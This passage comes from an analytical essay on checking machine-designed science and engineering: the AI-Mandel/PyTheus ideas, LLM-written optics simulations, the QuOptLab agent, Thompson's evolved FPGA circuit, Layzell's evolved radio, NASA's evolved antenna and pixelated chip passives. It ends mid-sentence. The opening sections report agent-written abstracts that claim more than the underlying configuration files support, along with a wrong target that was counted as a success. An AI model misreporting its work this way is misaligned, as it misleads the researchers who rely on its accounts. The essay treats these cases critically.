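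An implementation counts as successful if PyTheus ran and returned a design for the target in the configuration file, whether or not that target matches the idea. Arlt and colleagues print enough material to check the match for the seven selected ideas. For the exchange of two distant qubits, the file lists the correct four cases: 00 stays 00, 01 becomes 10, 10 becomes 01, and 11 stays 11.

The file for the SUM gate seems to contain mistakes. This gate acts on two photons with three levels each. The first photon keeps its level, *i*, while the second changes from *j* to *i* + *j*, starting again at 0 after 2. Six of the nine listed cases are correct, but these three are not:

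| Input | Correct output | Output in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Three different inputs now lead to 0, 0, so the operation can't be reversed, but a quantum gate of this kind must be reversible. Unless the printed file differs from the one the agents used, PyTheus searched for the wrong operation and the system counted the result as a success. This idea contributed to one of the papers, so it may still have been useful to people who knew what the gate should do.

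In two other cases, the agents' abstract describes much more than the file contains. The abstract for a "quantum perceptron", modelled on the basic unit of a neural network, describes an output that depends on adjustable weights. The target in the file has no weights. It is an ordinary AND operation, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The other abstract describes a simulated phase transition in the Kitaev chain, a theoretical model of a superconducting wire, controlled by the reflectivity of a beamsplitter. The file has no reflectivity to vary. Its target is one entangled pair of photons on two paths with no common source, which is close to the task that PyTheus had solved before the Nanjing experiment. The researchers' own summary of what appears to be the same idea instead describes teleporting a quantum state around a closed loop, and leaves open what design would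 make this work.

The agents' text also missed that the design for exchanging two qubits contains a new form of quantum teleportation, which Arlt and colleagues discovered by accident while analysing it. They acknowledge that AI-Mandel could not recognise the connection. They value the design because Alice and Bob need no shared entanglement, but the agents' abstract describes it as using sources of entangled pairs.

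These abstracts are fluent and use the right technical terms whether or not the file supports them, so a reader can learn what a design does only by reading the target and calculating the output.

### When the simulation is machine-written too

PyTheus at least computes its results with a fixed program that people wrote. *Anubuddhi* (Rithvik, 2025) presents a system in which the language model also writes the simulation. A user describes the experiment they want in a sentence, and the system produces a layout of optical parts and then code to simulate it.

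In more than 50 preliminary trials, Rithvik found that the model sometimes wrote code that ran without errors but simulated the wrong physics. For example, the design might call for Hong-Ou-Mandel interference, in which two identical photons arriving together at a beamsplitter leave by the same side, but the code might model ordinary interference. Attempts to repair such code often broke parts that had worked. Rithvik added a review before the code runs and another afterwards that scores, from 0 to 10, how well the simulation matches the design. A language model does the scoring in both reviews.

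The system reached scores of 8 or 9 on 13 well-known experiments. Rithvik warns that a high score indicates that a simulation has the right structure, and that an expert must still check the numbers. In one of his examples, a simulation of Hong-Ou-Mandel interference scored 9, but its coincidence count fell from 20,761 to 2,983 when the photons arrived together, which gives a visibility of 0.75 instead of the expected 0.93. Rithvik attributes the difference mainly to random variation in the counts, but with so many counts, this should change the visibility by only about 0.004. Part of the difference probably comes from how visibility is defined. The value 0.75 is the drop divided by the sum of the two counts, and dividing by the larger count instead gives 0.86. The remaining gap is still far too large for chance, so the simulation must contain some other effect or an error.

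GRACE, Hill and Ryoo's agent for particle detectors, includes a different kind of check, which compares the simulation's output with textbook physics. For example, a detector cannot register more photons than the particles produced, and the amount of light should grow in proportion to the energy deposited. The check also flags a light yield that differs from the prediction by more than a factor of two. Such rules will miss subtle mistakes, but they don't depend on a language model's judgment of the code.

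### Explanations that an agent can test

An explanation from a language model deserves more trust if it predicts something that a later measurement could contradict. In *QuOptLab*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a virtual optics laboratory with a simulated robot arm, cameras and instruments, and gave it to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The agent takes measurements, suggests what limits the result, changes the method or the device, and measures again.

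One task was to measure the thickness of transparent films, about 500 nanometres thick, from their interference patterns. The agent knew the true thickness of five samples and could use them to improve its method over six rounds. Li and colleagues tested each version on 20 other samples. In the best of three runs under normal conditions, the mean squared error fell from 7.13 to 0.066 square nanometres, so the typical error fell from about 2.7 nanometres to 0.26. In the best runs under harder conditions, the mean squared error fell less, from 4.94 to 2.08 square nanometres with heavy light loss and from 3.43 to 0.421 with strong background light.

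The separate test samples make it hard for the agent to succeed by fitting its method to the five known samples. In one run, the agent added a correction based on the spacing of the interference fringes, then removed it in the next round because new measurements did not support it. In another run, it collected more photons but kept an error caused by variations in the glass under the film, which Li and colleagues identified afterwards in their own analysis.

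The other task was to improve an edge coupler, a tapered structure that passes light from a chip into an optical fibre. An early change sent more light into the fibre while barely changing the total that left the chip. The agent suggested that the shape of the beam now matched the fibre better. Later designs tested this explanation. One emitted more light in total than another but sent less into the fibre, as expected if the beam's shape matters. After five rounds and 15 designs, the best coupler transferred 91.98% of the light, up from 85.81% at the start.

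The agent then looked for the cause of the remaining loss. About 97.9% of the light leaving the best design entered the fibre, so a poor match could account for only about 2 percentage points. Roughly 6% of the light never left the chip in a usable form. The agent suspected reflection where the coupler's plastic meets the air. This is plausible: if the plastic has a refractive index of about 1.57, a flat surface should reflect

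[(1.57 − 1) / (1.57 + 1)]² ≈ 5%.

The obvious test is to add an anti-reflection coating, but the simulation did not allow one, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis.

Engineers already knew that a coupler's output should match the fibre, and all 15 designs kept the basic structure of the human design they started from. Li and colleagues say the agent tended to make small changes whose effects are easier to interpret. Such changes made its explanations easier to test, but they also kept the search away from the unfamiliar layouts that make programs such as Urania interesting.

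All the measurements took place inside the simulation, and Li and colleagues say the virtual laboratory itself needs further checks. They plan to manufacture some of the couplers and measure them.

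## An evolved circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator, scoring each candidate by measuring what it did on the chip. The finished circuit performed its task almost perfectly. Thompson and a colleague later explained much of how it works, but they never identified the part that measures time.

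### The task and the score

Thompson (1997) describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite at any time. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits specified each configuration of these cells, so about 10⁵⁴² configurations were possible.

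The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer can do this easily with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the 1-kilohertz wave takes a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long. A press article by Clive Davidson, reposted on swisswuff.ch as *Creatures from primordial silicone*, says the task appeared impossible for a human designer. That makes sense only with these restrictions. Thompson writes that many people thought the task could not be done under them.

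To score a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the chip and fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|*k*₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

Thompson chose *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. When he had set both to 1, small differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave such circuits some credit, and the search never progressed beyond them. In earlier attempts he had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which failed because the search had no small improvements to build on.

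Thompson started with 50 random configurations, none of which showed any ability to do the task. In each generation, the program kept the best configuration and bred 49 others, mainly from the higher-ranked ones. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. Testing 50 circuits per generation made 250,000 tests, which at five seconds each take just over two weeks, consistent with the two to three weeks he reports.

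The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any square wave above 4.5 kilohertz and 0 volts for any below 1.6 kilohertz, so both tones were well inside its working range.

### Cells that seemed to be unconnected

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program chose cells at random, one at a time, and held each cell's output at a constant value, leaving it that way if the score did not fall. The circuit needed 32 cells, including a few with no path to the output.

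This kind of simplification depends on how small a loss the test can measure. Fixing a single cell in the top-left corner changed the score too little for the program to detect, but the damage was obvious once it had fixed several. Thompson had to check these cells himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The unconnected cells made the circuit famous. Dharna and colleagues observe that stories of this kind mostly circulate as informal anecdotes, and one widely shared passage, apparently from Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, exaggerates. It says that there were five such cells and that disabling any one of them destroyed the chip's ability to distinguish the tones. According to Thompson, holding the function of one of the top-left cells constant only caused stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to a cell at the bottom right severely degraded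 the circuit, even though the output of that cell's function was not connected to anything. However, two of the circuit's working connections did run through that cell.

Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The later analysis found that all of the cells lie on or next to the path of signals whose timing is critical, which is why such a small influence could matter. When the analysts varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, the output degraded in much the same way as when they interfered with the cells.

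### How the circuit times a pulse

*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (Thompson and Layzell, 1999) redraws the circuit as a diagram of ordinary logic gates and divides it into three parts, all containing loops. When the input goes high, it breaks the loops in the first two parts, and every gate there settles to a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which supplies the output, holds its state.

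The input stays high for half of each cycle, which is 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one. The output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds after the input falls. The circuit therefore responds to the length of the high pulse, even though nothing in the circuit seems to change for more than 99.9% of that pulse.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals one at a time to an external pin and saw no activity. A detector they built from two cells found no very short pulses travelling round the loops. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips ever distinguished the tones.

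The researchers then examined the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams.

The final circuit seems to work in a similar way. The pulse leaves some trace in the first part, which then begins to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second step well enough to simulate it, but they could not identify the trace. They ruled out continuing circuit activity, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and heating of the chip by its own current. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the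 pulse.

Circuits with loops can work properly for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a five-second test would almost certainly miss. Thompson and Layzell could conclude from their incomplete explanation that this is very unlikely here, because the high half of every cycle returns all the gates to the same state. They could not use it to predict how the circuit would behave on another chip, because they had not identified the property that its timing depends on.

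### Heated, cooled and moved

Thompson had to test the circuit to find out how temperature affected it. He warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit worked perfectly across the temperatures the chip had experienced during evolution, a range of about 10°C centred on 31°C. At 43°C, the output for the 10-kilohertz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5°C the output for the 1-kilohertz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit gets worse gradually because heat and cold shift the frequencies it separates, whereas digital circuits usually behave the same at every temperature until they reach their limits and then fail abruptly.

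Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population again contained a circuit with a perfect score.

The widely shared passage also says that the design did not work reliably on other chips of the same type, and this claim is better supported. Thompson's first paper describes no such test, but the 1999 article reports that the design performed worse on a nominally identical chip, without saying by how much.

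### Oscillators that used the laboratory

Anyone testing an electronic circuit would think of varying the temperature or the chip. Layzell ran a related experiment in which some of the conditions that mattered were much harder to guess. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and set a target of 25 kilohertz. For signals above 60 hertz, the score was

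*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*ₜ the target, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples. The second term rewards a steady signal near the target. The first rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to start from.

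Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds that a test lasted. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. The exploit needed both the gap in the objective function and a source of radio waves in the room.

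Retellings usually mention only the radio. The *New Scientist* report quoted in jmason.ie's *Evolving circuits* (2002) describes a circuit "turning itself into a radio receiver", so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that the experiment produced no oscillator. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits a team from Duke University, perhaps because a Duke web page hosts a copy of the paper. But Jon Bird was at Sussex, and Layzell was by then at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol.

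Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that followed the rules were hard to understand. When the researchers replaced the transistors in one with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. Simulated versions that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had given them a path to ground. Once he knew this, he put a resistance in its place in a simulation, and the simulated circuit worked.

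Other oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Such a circuit worked again after the experimenters reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off, but only if they set the board's switches in the original order. It apparently depended on something like a leftover charge that formed only when the switches closed in that order.

These circuits all passed a physical test, and their behavior in it was real. But each result was obtained under particular conditions, including the wiring, the instruments, the furniture and the order in which somebody switched things on. Most of these conditions make no difference, but without an explanation nobody knows which ones do, so nobody can tell whether a second test under slightly different conditions has included a change that matters. In the oscilloscope case, the explanation narrowed the list to one condition that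 an engineer could supply.

### Evolving under varied conditions

Thompson planned to solve this by varying the conditions during the search. He would test each candidate on about ten chips from separate production batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with a range of voltages, and score it on its performance under all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search down. He had some reason for optimism, because his first circuit tolerated the temperatures it was exposed to during evolution even though temperature was not part of the score. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

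Thompson warned that success was not certain, because no search can include every combination of conditions. A search also varies only the conditions that its designers thought to vary. Testing each circuit on ten chips would penalise one that relied on the stray capacitance of a single chip, but not one that relied on an oscilloscope connected to all ten or on a switching order that the program always used.

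Engineers could also accept that a design fits only one device and adapt it to each new one. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, mention mobile phone filters in which an evolutionary algorithm corrects for small differences between components after manufacture. Thompson needed 100 generations in the new region of his chip, which comes to about seven hours at five seconds per test. That might be acceptable for a few special instruments, but each copy would be a slightly different circuit and would need its own test.

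For years, this kind of experiment was hard to repeat on newer chips because manufacturers did not document how the configuration bits control the cells. Open-source tools have since made it easier, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents a newly evolved circuit for distinguishing tones.

Engineers can also restrict the search to components and connections whose behaviour they can predict. Bird and Layzell agree that this makes the circuits easier to understand, but it also rules out any advantage an unconventional design might have had.

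## An evolved spacecraft antenna and machine-designed radio chips

A search program has far fewer hidden effects to rely on when it designs a piece of shaped metal than it did with Thompson's chip. The metal has no transistors, memory or power supply, and physicists have known the equations that govern it since the nineteenth century. Engineers working with NASA and at Princeton University have used programs to design metal shapes for radio equipment. The shapes often made little sense to professional antenna and circuit designers, but engineers accepted them because they performed well when measured.

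### A bent wire for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms with fuel, to study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetosphere. Each had one antenna on top and one on the bottom. The mission's managers hired a contractor, who designed a conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms to design an alternative.

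An antenna's gain in some direction is the strength of its signal there compared with an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The mission originally required a gain of at least 0 decibels, which means no weaker than the imaginary antenna, at every angle from 40° to 80° away from the vertical, all the way round. The antenna also had to reflect little of the power fed into it. Engineers express this through the voltage standing wave ratio *V*, and the reflected share of the power is

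[(*V* − 1) / (*V* + 1)]².

The limits were 1.2 (a reflection of about 0.8%) at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 megahertz and 1.5 (about 4%) at the receiving frequency of 7,209 megahertz. The whole antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

The program stored instructions for building an antenna, which the team had adapted from earlier work on robots made of rods. One instruction added a straight wire of a given length and moved to its far end. Three others rotated the direction of the next wire about the *x*, *y* or *z* axis. The program followed these instructions to build one arm, then placed three copies of it around the vertical axis, 90° apart. Hornby, Lohn and Linden mention a second algorithm that described the antenna by a list of numbers instead. One of the two algorithms allowed the arms to branch and the other did not,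 according to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

A simulator computed each candidate's behaviour, and the objective function multiplied three terms, which the search tried to make small:

score = (reflection term) × (gain error) × (outlier term).

The gain error measured how far the gain fell short across the required angles, and the outlier term counted the directions in which it was below the minimum. The reflection term penalized designs heavily above the required limits, less just below them, and not at all below a ratio of 1.1. A design therefore did not score better by sacrificing gain for a reduction in reflection that the mission did not need. SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours of computing, and Microwave Journal describes the computer as a cluster of eighty PCs.

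### The contractor's antenna as a baseline

The team measured the antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite, because each satellite would carry two. Two of the contractor's antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, a mixed pair reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. Linden and colleagues do not define efficiency here, but they attribute the advantage to high gain over a wider range of angles, which would let the satellite send data at full speed more of the time or use less power. The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, which feeds the wires of the helix in the right sequence. The team estimates that the evolved antenna took three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the contractor's.

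These figures come from the designers, and the baseline is one contractor's antenna, which may not be the best a person could have made. The caption to the measured patterns identifies the evolved antenna as ST5-104.33, which is not the one that later flew. Still, the rise from 38% to 93% was measured on hardware and is much too large to depend on details of the definition.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

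While the first evolved antennas were going through flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels, about a third of the imaginary antenna's strength, at all angles within 40° of the vertical.

No antenna with four identical arms could meet that requirement. The signals from the horizontal currents in opposite arms cancel directly above the antenna, and vertical currents do not radiate in that direction, so the gain has a null there. The team knew this from the symmetry, without a simulation. The symmetry argument is an explanation in the demanding sense, although it covers only one property of the antenna and does not explain the wire's particular bends.

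They therefore searched for a single arm. They also ruled out branches because the workshop had struggled to make branching antennas precisely enough. Variation in gain around the axis would make the signal fluctuate as the satellites spun at about 40 revolutions a minute, so the team replaced the outlier term with one that penalised this variation.

The new gain error treated each direction separately. For angles up to 80° from the vertical, a gain of *g* decibels cost

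- nothing if *g* was 2 or more;
- 2 − *g* if *g* was between 0 and 2;
- 2 − 3*g* if *g* was below 0.

A gain of 1 decibel thus received a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 decibel received 5. The program multiplied each penalty by a weight and added up the results. At the transmitting frequency, the weight was 4 at 70° and only 0.4 near the vertical. The target of 2 decibels was higher than the mission required, which left some room for errors in simulating and building the antenna.

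The redesign took less than a month, including a prototype. The team could change the objective function and search again, although a hand-designed antenna might have been easier to adapt because its designer would know what each part was for.

NASA tested the new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, in a chamber at Goddard Space Flight Center whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. Tech Briefs reports that workshops then built flight-qualified versions and installed them on the spacecraft. The satellites were launched on 22 March 2006 with this design as one of their antennas, so the 93% figure for two evolved antennas may not apply to the satellites as flown. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space. They report that the spacecraft operated successfully throughout the mission but give no measurements of the antenna's gain in orbit.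 The flight therefore shows that the antenna was good enough for the mission, but the chamber test is better evidence of how well it performed.

The team also designed an antenna for a planned NASA communications satellite, TDRS-C. Here they were more explicit about the simulator's limits, and aimed for a gain a quarter of a decibel above the required value because "simulation is never completely accurate". They ran about 150 searches and then two rounds of refinement, which together allowed up to about 25 million evaluations. One of the final designs exceeded the specification. The team checked and slightly retuned it in a more accurate simulator, then built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

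### Metal patterns on a chip

A radio chip needs metal structures between its transistors to filter, split and combine signals, and to pass power from one stage to the next with little reflection. Engineers normally start from a known layout, such as a coil or a length of line, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the available area into a grid and has a program choose which squares to fill with metal. The results look rather like QR codes. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) uses grids of 18 by 18 squares, which allow 2³²⁴ patterns, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷.

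A full electromagnetic solver is too slow to test many of these patterns, so the group trains a neural network as a surrogate model that predicts a pattern's scattering parameters. These parameters measure how much of a wave entering at one connection, or port, comes out at each port, and with what delay. Once a search finds a pattern that meets the specification, the solver checks it and a factory makes the chip. Karahan, Liu and Sengupta presented an early version of the method in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. A broader version, for structures with several ports, appeared in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024.

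In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said of the patterns, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Live Science reported that the manufactured chips performed better than existing designs. But Princeton's press release, reprinted as Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), warns that the programs can also produce arrangements with elements that do not work, and that human designers still have to correct them.

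Liu, Karahan and Sengupta used a machine-designed pattern to connect one of the group's amplifiers to its output. The amplifier delivers 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%, and its maximum power stays within 3 decibels of the peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. They say this band is wider than that of any other reported silicon amplifier for these frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20%, which is a narrower claim than "better than existing designs" and easier to check.

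### Surrogate, solver and measurement

The neural network's predictions can differ from the solver's results, and those results can differ from how the finished device performs. The first kind of error is usually more dangerous. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding a single square of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. A neural network tends to underestimate such jumps because it estimates new patterns from similar ones in its training data, so a search guided by the network is more likely to pick layouts whose performance the network overestimates.

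To fix this, they use the solver during the search. A generative model starts with several grids of random noise and gradually turns them into layouts. At a few points in this process, the solver computes each layout's response. The program works out how the response tends to change with the layout, and shifts each layout towards the target. The solver then tests the final layouts again. This takes more computing than relying on the surrogate alone, but the solver's results can correct a search that is heading in the wrong direction before the design is finished.

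A surrogate can be more accurate for the designs a search selects than for ordinary test patterns. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reports an average error of 0.72 gigahertz in the predicted frequency of the main reflection dip for test patterns, but when the researchers checked four chosen designs in a full solver, three were within 0.2 gigahertz. The fourth was outside that range, and the predicted depth of its dip was also wrong by 5.5 decibels, a factor of about 3.5 in reflected power. The researchers think the smaller errors arose because they ran the search from many starting points and their way of choosing among the results favoured patterns that the surrogate predicted well, but four designs are too few to establish that.

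*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest test for the second gap, a filter designed in Sweden and Britain. The filter is a circuit-board part with a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each 0.9 millimetres wide. The researchers simulated 100,000 random patterns, then rotated and mirrored them to get 400,000 training examples. A neural network trained on these had an average error of 3.2%, and a genetic algorithm used the network to find a pattern that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones.

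The built filter loses less than 0.36 decibels up to 7 gigahertz, so at least 92% of the power gets through. Above 9.5 gigahertz, less than 1% gets through. Zhou and colleagues call the agreement between simulation and measurement excellent, but they show it as two sets of curves and do not quantify the difference.

Other groups have also measured whole amplifiers. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) presents two prototypes that differ only in the metal pattern that combines their outputs, illustrating that different patterns can do the same job. In the University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026), a program evolved networks of components without a fixed template and turned them into layouts. The resulting amplifier covers 3.2 to 4.3 gigahertz and has a peak output of 41.6 ± 0.8 dBm,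 or roughly 12 to 17 watts.

### Attempts to read the patterns

Zhou and colleagues also tried to see how their filter works by moving a small glass probe over it in steps of half a square. The probe contains a crystal that changes the polarisation of light according to the electric field, so it can map the field while barely disturbing it.

At frequencies the filter passes, the maps show a continuous path from input to output, with some squares touching only at their corners. A gap one square wide runs alongside the path, and isolated squares beyond the gap probably slow the wave. Standing waves appear near 8.2 gigahertz. At 10 gigahertz, the field stays close to the input and little power reaches the output. The researchers say this "somewhat" resembles a conventional filter made of coupled lines.

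That is a plausible partial explanation. If the isolated squares slow the wave, removing them should move the filter's cutoff to a higher frequency, but Zhou and colleagues do not report testing this.

Zhou and Sengupta at Princeton tested predictions of this kind in a simulator, using a language model to provide the explanation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, each metal pattern as rows of text characters and asked for an equivalent circuit of ordinary components and its frequency response. The model correctly traced the connections in all 22 layouts. Its predicted response curves had roughly the right shape but were about 16% too low in frequency for the eight patterns that a genetic algorithm had designed. When asked what frequency each of these eight was meant for, the model came within 15% for only three.

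The researchers then gave the model seven patterns that failed their specifications. It could change at most 12 squares and receive five solver results. It improved all seven, and five met the specification, although only two did so after its first edit. In one case, it identified a block of metal as a plate connected only to ground. It changed two squares to connect the plate to the signal path instead and predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels, while the solver calculated a loss of 0.456 decibels.

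The model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall for 21 of 26 edits. This is weaker evidence if most edits reduced the loss, since the model was trying to reduce it and presumably expected to succeed. Its predictions of the size of the loss are stronger evidence. At 40 gigahertz they were almost exactly right on average, while at 80 gigahertz they were about a quarter too low. Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the repairs with a simple search limited to the same number of edits and simulations, so the successful repairs do not show how much the explanation helped. They also did not manufacture the repaired patterns.

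### Why measurement is enough for these parts

Engineers can accept a part on measurement alone if they can test it under all the conditions in which it will have to work. They list those conditions, measure the finished part across the full range of each, and compare the results with the specification. This is practical for antennas and metal patterns.

A passive metal structure with two ports responds in proportion to the signal and transmits equally well in both directions, so three complex numbers, or six ordinary ones, describe everything it does to the connected circuits at any one frequency. Zhou and colleagues' network predicts these at 19 frequencies, for a total of 114 numbers. Nobody could summarise Thompson's circuit this way, because its output depended on what had happened earlier.

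The physics also limits how narrow a resonance between two test points can be. A resonance at frequency *f* is about *f*/*Q* wide, where *Q*, the quality factor, is higher when less energy is lost. Zhou and Sengupta take 20 as a typical value for a coil on a chip, so a resonance at 40 gigahertz would be about 2 gigahertz wide, and an ordinary frequency sweep would not miss it. The much narrower resonances in the gravitational wave search were possible because the simulated mirrors lost almost no light.

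A similar argument applies to directions. The smallest features in an antenna's pattern are roughly as wide as the wavelength divided by the antenna's size. For Space Technology 5, this is

3.5 cm / 15 cm ≈ 0.23 radians, or about 13°.

Measurements every 5° would catch such features. The satellite's body is larger and can add finer ripples, so the full test has to include the body or a mock-up of it. An antenna depends on nearby metal, as some of Layzell's oscillators depended on the equipment around them, but antenna engineers know this and can test for it.

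If a part's measurements match the simulation across its whole band, the part most likely works because of the physics in the simulator, since an unknown effect would have to reproduce the computed curve at every frequency. Engineers can then use the simulator with more confidence to predict the effects of small changes in dimensions or materials. Thompson had no simulation that matched his circuit.

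Finally, a factory can cheaply make many chips with the same pattern, and engineers can measure a sample to see how much they vary. They need to check this because a pattern might depend on dimensions that the factory cannot control closely. In FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, the researchers say their machine-designed devices keep their performance under small manufacturing variations. Changing a single square, which altered the response in Saha and colleagues' example, is a much larger change than a normal manufacturing error, but the result is a reason to test each design instead of assuming that all of them are robust.

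Amplifiers need more tests because transistors do not respond in proportion to the signal. An amplifier that works with one weak tone may distort a strong signal or several signals at once. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested theirs with fast data signals, including some in three bands at the same time. Temperature and ageing add further conditions, and there can be too many combinations to test them all.

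A design is also harder to repair when no one can explain how it works. Zhou and Sengupta write that if performance shifts after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong. They can usually discard the pattern and search for another, but that would be a much less attractive option for a one-of-a-kind scientific instrument. Sengupta's group is working to make such searches routine. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (August 2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a project with other universities and industry partners to turn the approach into automated design tools.

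## Two disputed claims: new materials and chip floorplans

Engineers could accept the evolved antennas and the machine-designed metal patterns because they measured the finished parts against a specification. Two other results, both published in *Nature*, led to long disputes over how they were checked. A laboratory in Berkeley reported that its robots had made dozens of new compounds, and critics replied that the laboratory's software had misread the X-ray measurements. Google reported that its program arranges the blocks of a computer chip at least as well as people do. Both sides of that dispute judge a finished layout by much the same measures, but they disagree about how Google's program compares with people and older programs.

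### Forty-one compounds in seventeen days

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%) in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. Software searched it for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of structures known from experiments. This left 146 candidates that would survive in air, and the researchers chose those with easily obtained ingredients. Programs trained on published recipes suggested starting powders and a furnace temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it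 with X-rays. Another program analyzed the X-ray pattern, and if the target made up less than half of the product, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

The program that read the patterns therefore also decided when to stop trying. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. Suppose such a program wrongly reports success in 5% of attempts. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts is

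1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The 5% is only an illustration, but repeated attempts make any such error rate matter more.

### How an X-ray pattern identifies a compound

A crystal repeats the same small arrangement of atoms in every direction. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance *d* apart only at certain angles θ, the first of which satisfies

λ = 2*d* sin θ.

A powder contains crystals in every orientation, so an X-ray scan across a range of angles gives a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly, so the heights of the peaks depend on where each kind of atom is in that unit.

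Chemists usually interpret such a scan by Rietveld refinement. They choose a candidate structure, or a mixture of several, and calculate the pattern it should give. Then they adjust the spacings, the proportions of the mixture and the shapes of the peaks to make

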